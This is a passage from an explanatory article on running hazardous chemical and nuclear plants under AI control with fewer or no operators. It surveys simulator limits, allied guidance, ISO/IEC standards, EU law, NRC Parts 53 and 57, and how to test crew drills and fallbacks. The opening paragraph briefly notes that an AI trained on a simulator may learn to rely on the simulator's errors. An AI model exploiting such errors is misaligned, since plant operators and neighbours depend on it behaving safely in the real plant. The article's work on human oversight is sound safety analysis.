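But the simulator contains only the chemistry and faults that somebody put into it. A simulator built on the Dalton engineer's assumptions about heat could have shown that reactor staying cool in every run. If a dangerous situation missing from the simulator occurs at the real plant once in 1,000 years, no number of simulated years can show that accidents are rarer than that, unless some safeguard would also work in that situation. An AI trained on a simulator may also learn to rely on the simulator's errors.

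CISA and its partner agencies recommend starting with simple, fast tests, then moving to realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then testing in production. US nuclear rules are more specific about the simulators used to train and examine people. The federal regulation *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (eCFR) requires a company to keep testing its simulator for as long as it is in use, promptly correct any discrepancies or justify leaving them, and keep the model matched to the reactor's latest fuel load. A chemical company could apply the same standard to an AI's simulator, updating it whenever the catalyst, pipework or recipe changed.

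### Who should have to prove it

British law requires the company to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. According to *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025), the company must argue convincingly, with robust evidence, that all reasonably practicable controls are in place and that the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law does not require a numerical estimate of the risk, but nuclear companies normally calculate one because a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be too high to tolerate.

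There are good reasons to make the company show that the plant is safe without operators. The company keeps the savings from automation, while its neighbours bear part of the risk. Dismissing a crew is also hard to reverse, since new operators need time to learn the plant. But requiring near-certainty would protect existing practice however dangerous it was. If operators cause more accidents than they prevent, waiting another ten years for evidence would lead to avoidable deaths. A fairer test would analyse the staffed and unstaffed versions of the plant by the same method, and give the neighbours the benefit of the doubt where the results are close.

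Mascherona and colleagues do not expect fully autonomous control at nuclear plants soon, and they leave it out of their analysis. They think the main thing to prove is that control can pass safely between an AI and a person. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod led to excessive power within about 40 seconds. Their analysis identifies other ways a handover can go wrong, such as the AI asking for help too late or the operator taking over without understanding the state of the plant.

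*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, published by the American Nuclear Society, says that a highly autonomous plant where operators are still expected to step in when something unforeseen happens poses very different problems from one where they have only a basic manual shutdown.

A plant with one person standing by might need more evidence than a fully automated one, because its owner has to show that the AI, the protection systems and the handover to that person all work. Removing the person ends the risk of a bad handover but leaves no one to take over, so the owner then has to show that the plant will never need someone to.

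### Guidance and standards for AI

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including CISA, published guidance warning that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own. According to the guidance, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They can produce plausible but false information. Their developers also usually build in some randomness, so the same readings may not always produce the same answer, whereas an interlock must respond to the same readings in the same way every time.

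Where AI changes a plant's control logic, the agencies want points at which a person has to step in, for instance when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. They also advise companies to:

- set performance limits below which the plant goes back to a system without AI;
- make sure that each process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control;
- write down how to bypass or replace the AI, as part of the plant's safety and emergency procedures.

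The agencies see human involvement partly as training, because people who take part in decisions stay prepared for an emergency. All of their advice is voluntary, and they do not say how often crews should practise without AI or how well crews have to perform.

Advice on using AI in safety functions is still developing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI that carries out a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The ENEOS plant is an example of the second. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but doesn't set requirements.

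Its successor, TS 22440, will set them. The first part covers requirements for the same three uses and is meant to be applied together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the series considers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The third part, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Even when finished, the specification will bind a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires the company to follow it.

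### European law

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers only some of the AI that a hazardous plant might use. It classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in a product that EU law already requires an independent body to check, such as some pressure equipment. Chemical works are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, so the rules would apply to them mainly through their equipment.

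The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively while it is in use, and to stop it. The company using the AI must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A fully automated plant probably could not meet these requirements. It could still use a conventional interlock, because software that follows only rules written by people is not AI under the Act.

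The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for infrastructure and from 2 August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is also binding and applies from 20 January 2027. If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, an independent body must assess it before the manufacturer can sell it. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. The regulation covers machines such as compressors and inspection robots, but not whether a whole chemical process may run without staff.

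### Reactors that need no operator action

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written the most explicit test of whether a plant can stay safe without human help. It is in Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. A company that chooses this route must comply with it. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets out five conditions, which in plain terms are:

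1. The plant meets its safety limits without relying on human action to control an accident.
2. The risk assessment shows the same for the events it analyses.
3. No function needed for safety depends on a human action that the analysis counts on.
4. Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not create a credible need for manual operation.
5. The plant's layers of defence are adequate without any important human action.

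Dalton's reactor would have failed a chemical version of this test at the first condition. The imagined reactor might pass the first three if its recipe adds one ingredient slowly and its relief valve is large enough. The fourth condition is harder to meet because it also covers mistakes in maintenance. A technician who leaves the interlock bypassed has disabled a safety feature, as did whoever left the lever down at Buncefield. To meet it, the company would need equipment that makes these mistakes impossible or harmless, such as a bypass that stops the feed.

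Part 53 also gives companies more freedom in how they show that a design is safe. NRC's *Part 53* explains that designers no longer have to satisfy the single-failure criterion, a fixed rule that a safety function must survive the failure of any one component. They instead use risk assessment, layers of defence and performance monitoring, so the quality of their argument matters more than it did under a simple check.

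A reactor that passes all five tests still has licensed operators, though they may work elsewhere. According to the eCFR, they must be able to start a shutdown, judge an emergency and send out maintenance crews. The company must keep the number of staff the NRC approved.

eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows a reactor to adjust its output automatically to meet outside demand if a protection system, a control system or an operator can immediately refuse a dangerous request. Software may therefore refuse some requests that operators would have to refuse elsewhere. But a licensed person must first approve any emergency action that would break a condition of the licence.

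In May 2026 the NRC proposed going further for very small reactors. *Proposed Part 57* would let companies apply to run them remotely or autonomously (NRC, 2026). To qualify, a reactor could hold at most ten tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium, compared with about 70 to 150 tonnes in the large conventional reactors the NRC examined. It would also need passive cooling, and its power would have to fall naturally as the temperature rose.

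The security test resembles Marszal's review. The company would assess whether off-site radiation doses would stay within limits after sabotage, even if every attempt at mitigation and recovery failed. If it could not show that, it would have to meet further security requirements.

The proposal allows sites with no staff, but a licensed operator somewhere would still need to be able to shut the reactor down immediately. The NRC gives operators the authority to depart from the licence in an emergency because it "cannot predict every possible scenario". Operators keep this authority even for reactors where the NRC expects them to have no role in safety. The NRC therefore accepts the critics' argument about unforeseen faults, even though it is trying to make licensing easier.

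According to Power Magazine, Part 57 could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet of reactors. This works if the reactors have problems one at a time. If a faulty update affected 20 of them at once, the operator would have an average of three minutes for each in the first hour.

Part 57 was not yet final in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order that led to both rules.

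The rules and guidance differ in legal force and in how much room they leave for a plant without operators:

| Document | Binding? | Could a plant have no operators? |
|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance on AI, 2025 | No | It advises limiting AI control without a human in the loop |
| TR 5469 and TS 22440 | No; parts of TS 22440 in draft in 2026 | They concern safety functions, not staffing |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with a postponement proposed for high-risk AI | Probably not, if it uses high-risk AI |
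| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | It does not set staffing for a whole plant |
| NRC Part 53 | Yes, for companies that choose it | No, but operators may work remotely |
| NRC Part 57 | No, still a proposal in October 2026 | The site could be empty, with an operator elsewhere |

The nuclear rules don't apply to chemical plants, and a chemical reactor may not naturally slow down as it heats up. Even so, the five conditions are a useful model because they test whether the plant stays safe without people and don't depend on how capable its controller is.

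### Practising without AI

Some writers on AI safety propose that crews regularly prove they can run their plant without AI for a period such as 72 hours. The company would decide beforehand which events require switching the AI off, who may do it, and how quickly the crew must stabilize the process. Afterwards, the AI would only give advice for a while, so that engineers could compare its recommendations with what the crew did.

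Nuclear law already requires something similar of individual operators. Under Part 53, operators at reactors that depend on human action must pass a new examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails must stop those duties until they have retrained and passed. Operators at reactors that need no human action must also practise at the controls of the plant or a simulator, but the company can propose how often to re-examine them. Extending these requirements to chemical plants would address the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, and a full drill would also test whether the crew works well together.

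A drill shows that a crew can do the job but gives little evidence of how reliably. By the 3/*n* rule, 72 hours without a failure rules out only rates above one failure a day. A crew that passes every drill for five years, at four a year, could still have a failure rate of about one in seven. Supporting the one-in-ten failure rate assumed for the operator in the reactor calculation would take about 30 passes in a row, or seven and a half years at that pace.

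Drills can also make the plant less efficient. Four a year would put it under manual control for 288 hours, or 3.3% of the time. If AI saves 40% of the steam, as at the ENEOS column, running without it for those hours would raise yearly steam use by about 2%.

The danger added by the drills matters more. Suppose a plant has 0.1 dangerous upsets a year under AI, but would have one a year under manual control, and the drills raise the yearly total to about 0.13. If an unpractised crew misses half the upsets and a practised one misses a tenth, the number reaching the interlock still falls from 0.05 to 0.013 a year. In this example, the drills are worthwhile as long as the practised crew misses fewer than about 38% of upsets. Practice on a good simulator could provide part of the benefit without the extra upsets.

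The company should add simulated faults and floods of alarms, because a quiet 72 hours would not test the crew in an emergency. Running for 72 hours is also not always the right goal. If the imagined reactor can shut down safely in a few minutes, its crew mainly needs to show that it can recognise trouble and stop the reactor. Long periods of manual running matter more for a water works, which has to keep supplying a town, or for a process that is dangerous to shut down.

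### When nobody is left to practise

The owner of a fully automated plant could switch the AI off once a week to check that a conventional controller takes over or that the process reaches a safe state. The plant would complete 300 such tests in less than six years, enough to show a failure rate below 1%. A crew drilling four times a year would need 75 years to complete as many. However, the weekly test covers only the switch to a planned fallback, and human operators were there partly to handle problems that nobody had planned for.

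Outside engineers could test some of those problems by choosing faults without telling the AI's developers and introducing them on a simulator, or on the plant where that is safe. If the plant reached a safe state after each of 50 such faults, it could still fail on about 6% of similar ones. The result would also depend on how inventive the engineers were and how accurate the simulator was. But it would be better evidence than another year of normal operation, in which the AI might encounter no serious faults.

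The owner also has to show how long the plant stays safe with no power and no help. Suppose a storage tank takes 20 hours to reach a dangerous temperature after its refrigeration fails. A repair team that normally arrives in six hours has plenty of time to fix it, but a flood that delays the team for 30 hours would defeat the plan, as flooding defeated the efforts at Arkema. The owner would need to store less material, insulate the tank better or choose a product that tolerates warmth. If none of these changes gives the team enough time, someone has to stay at the plant.

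Before the last operators leave, the company can run one more trial with them. They would stay at their posts for several years but intervene only when they thought it necessary, and engineers would check whether the plant would have reached a safe state without each intervention. Three years without a necessary intervention would show that the need arises less than once a year, and the interlock and relief valve would have to handle the remaining cases. If an intervention proved necessary, the engineers would fix the fault it revealed and restart the count.

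Once the crew leaves, nobody is there to notice mistakes that happen to do no harm, so this evidence is no longer collected. Permission to run without operators should therefore lapse after a major change to the process or its software, or after a shutdown that nobody can explain. Operators would then return and run the plant until engineers had repeated the tests, so the company has to keep enough trained people available to send back.
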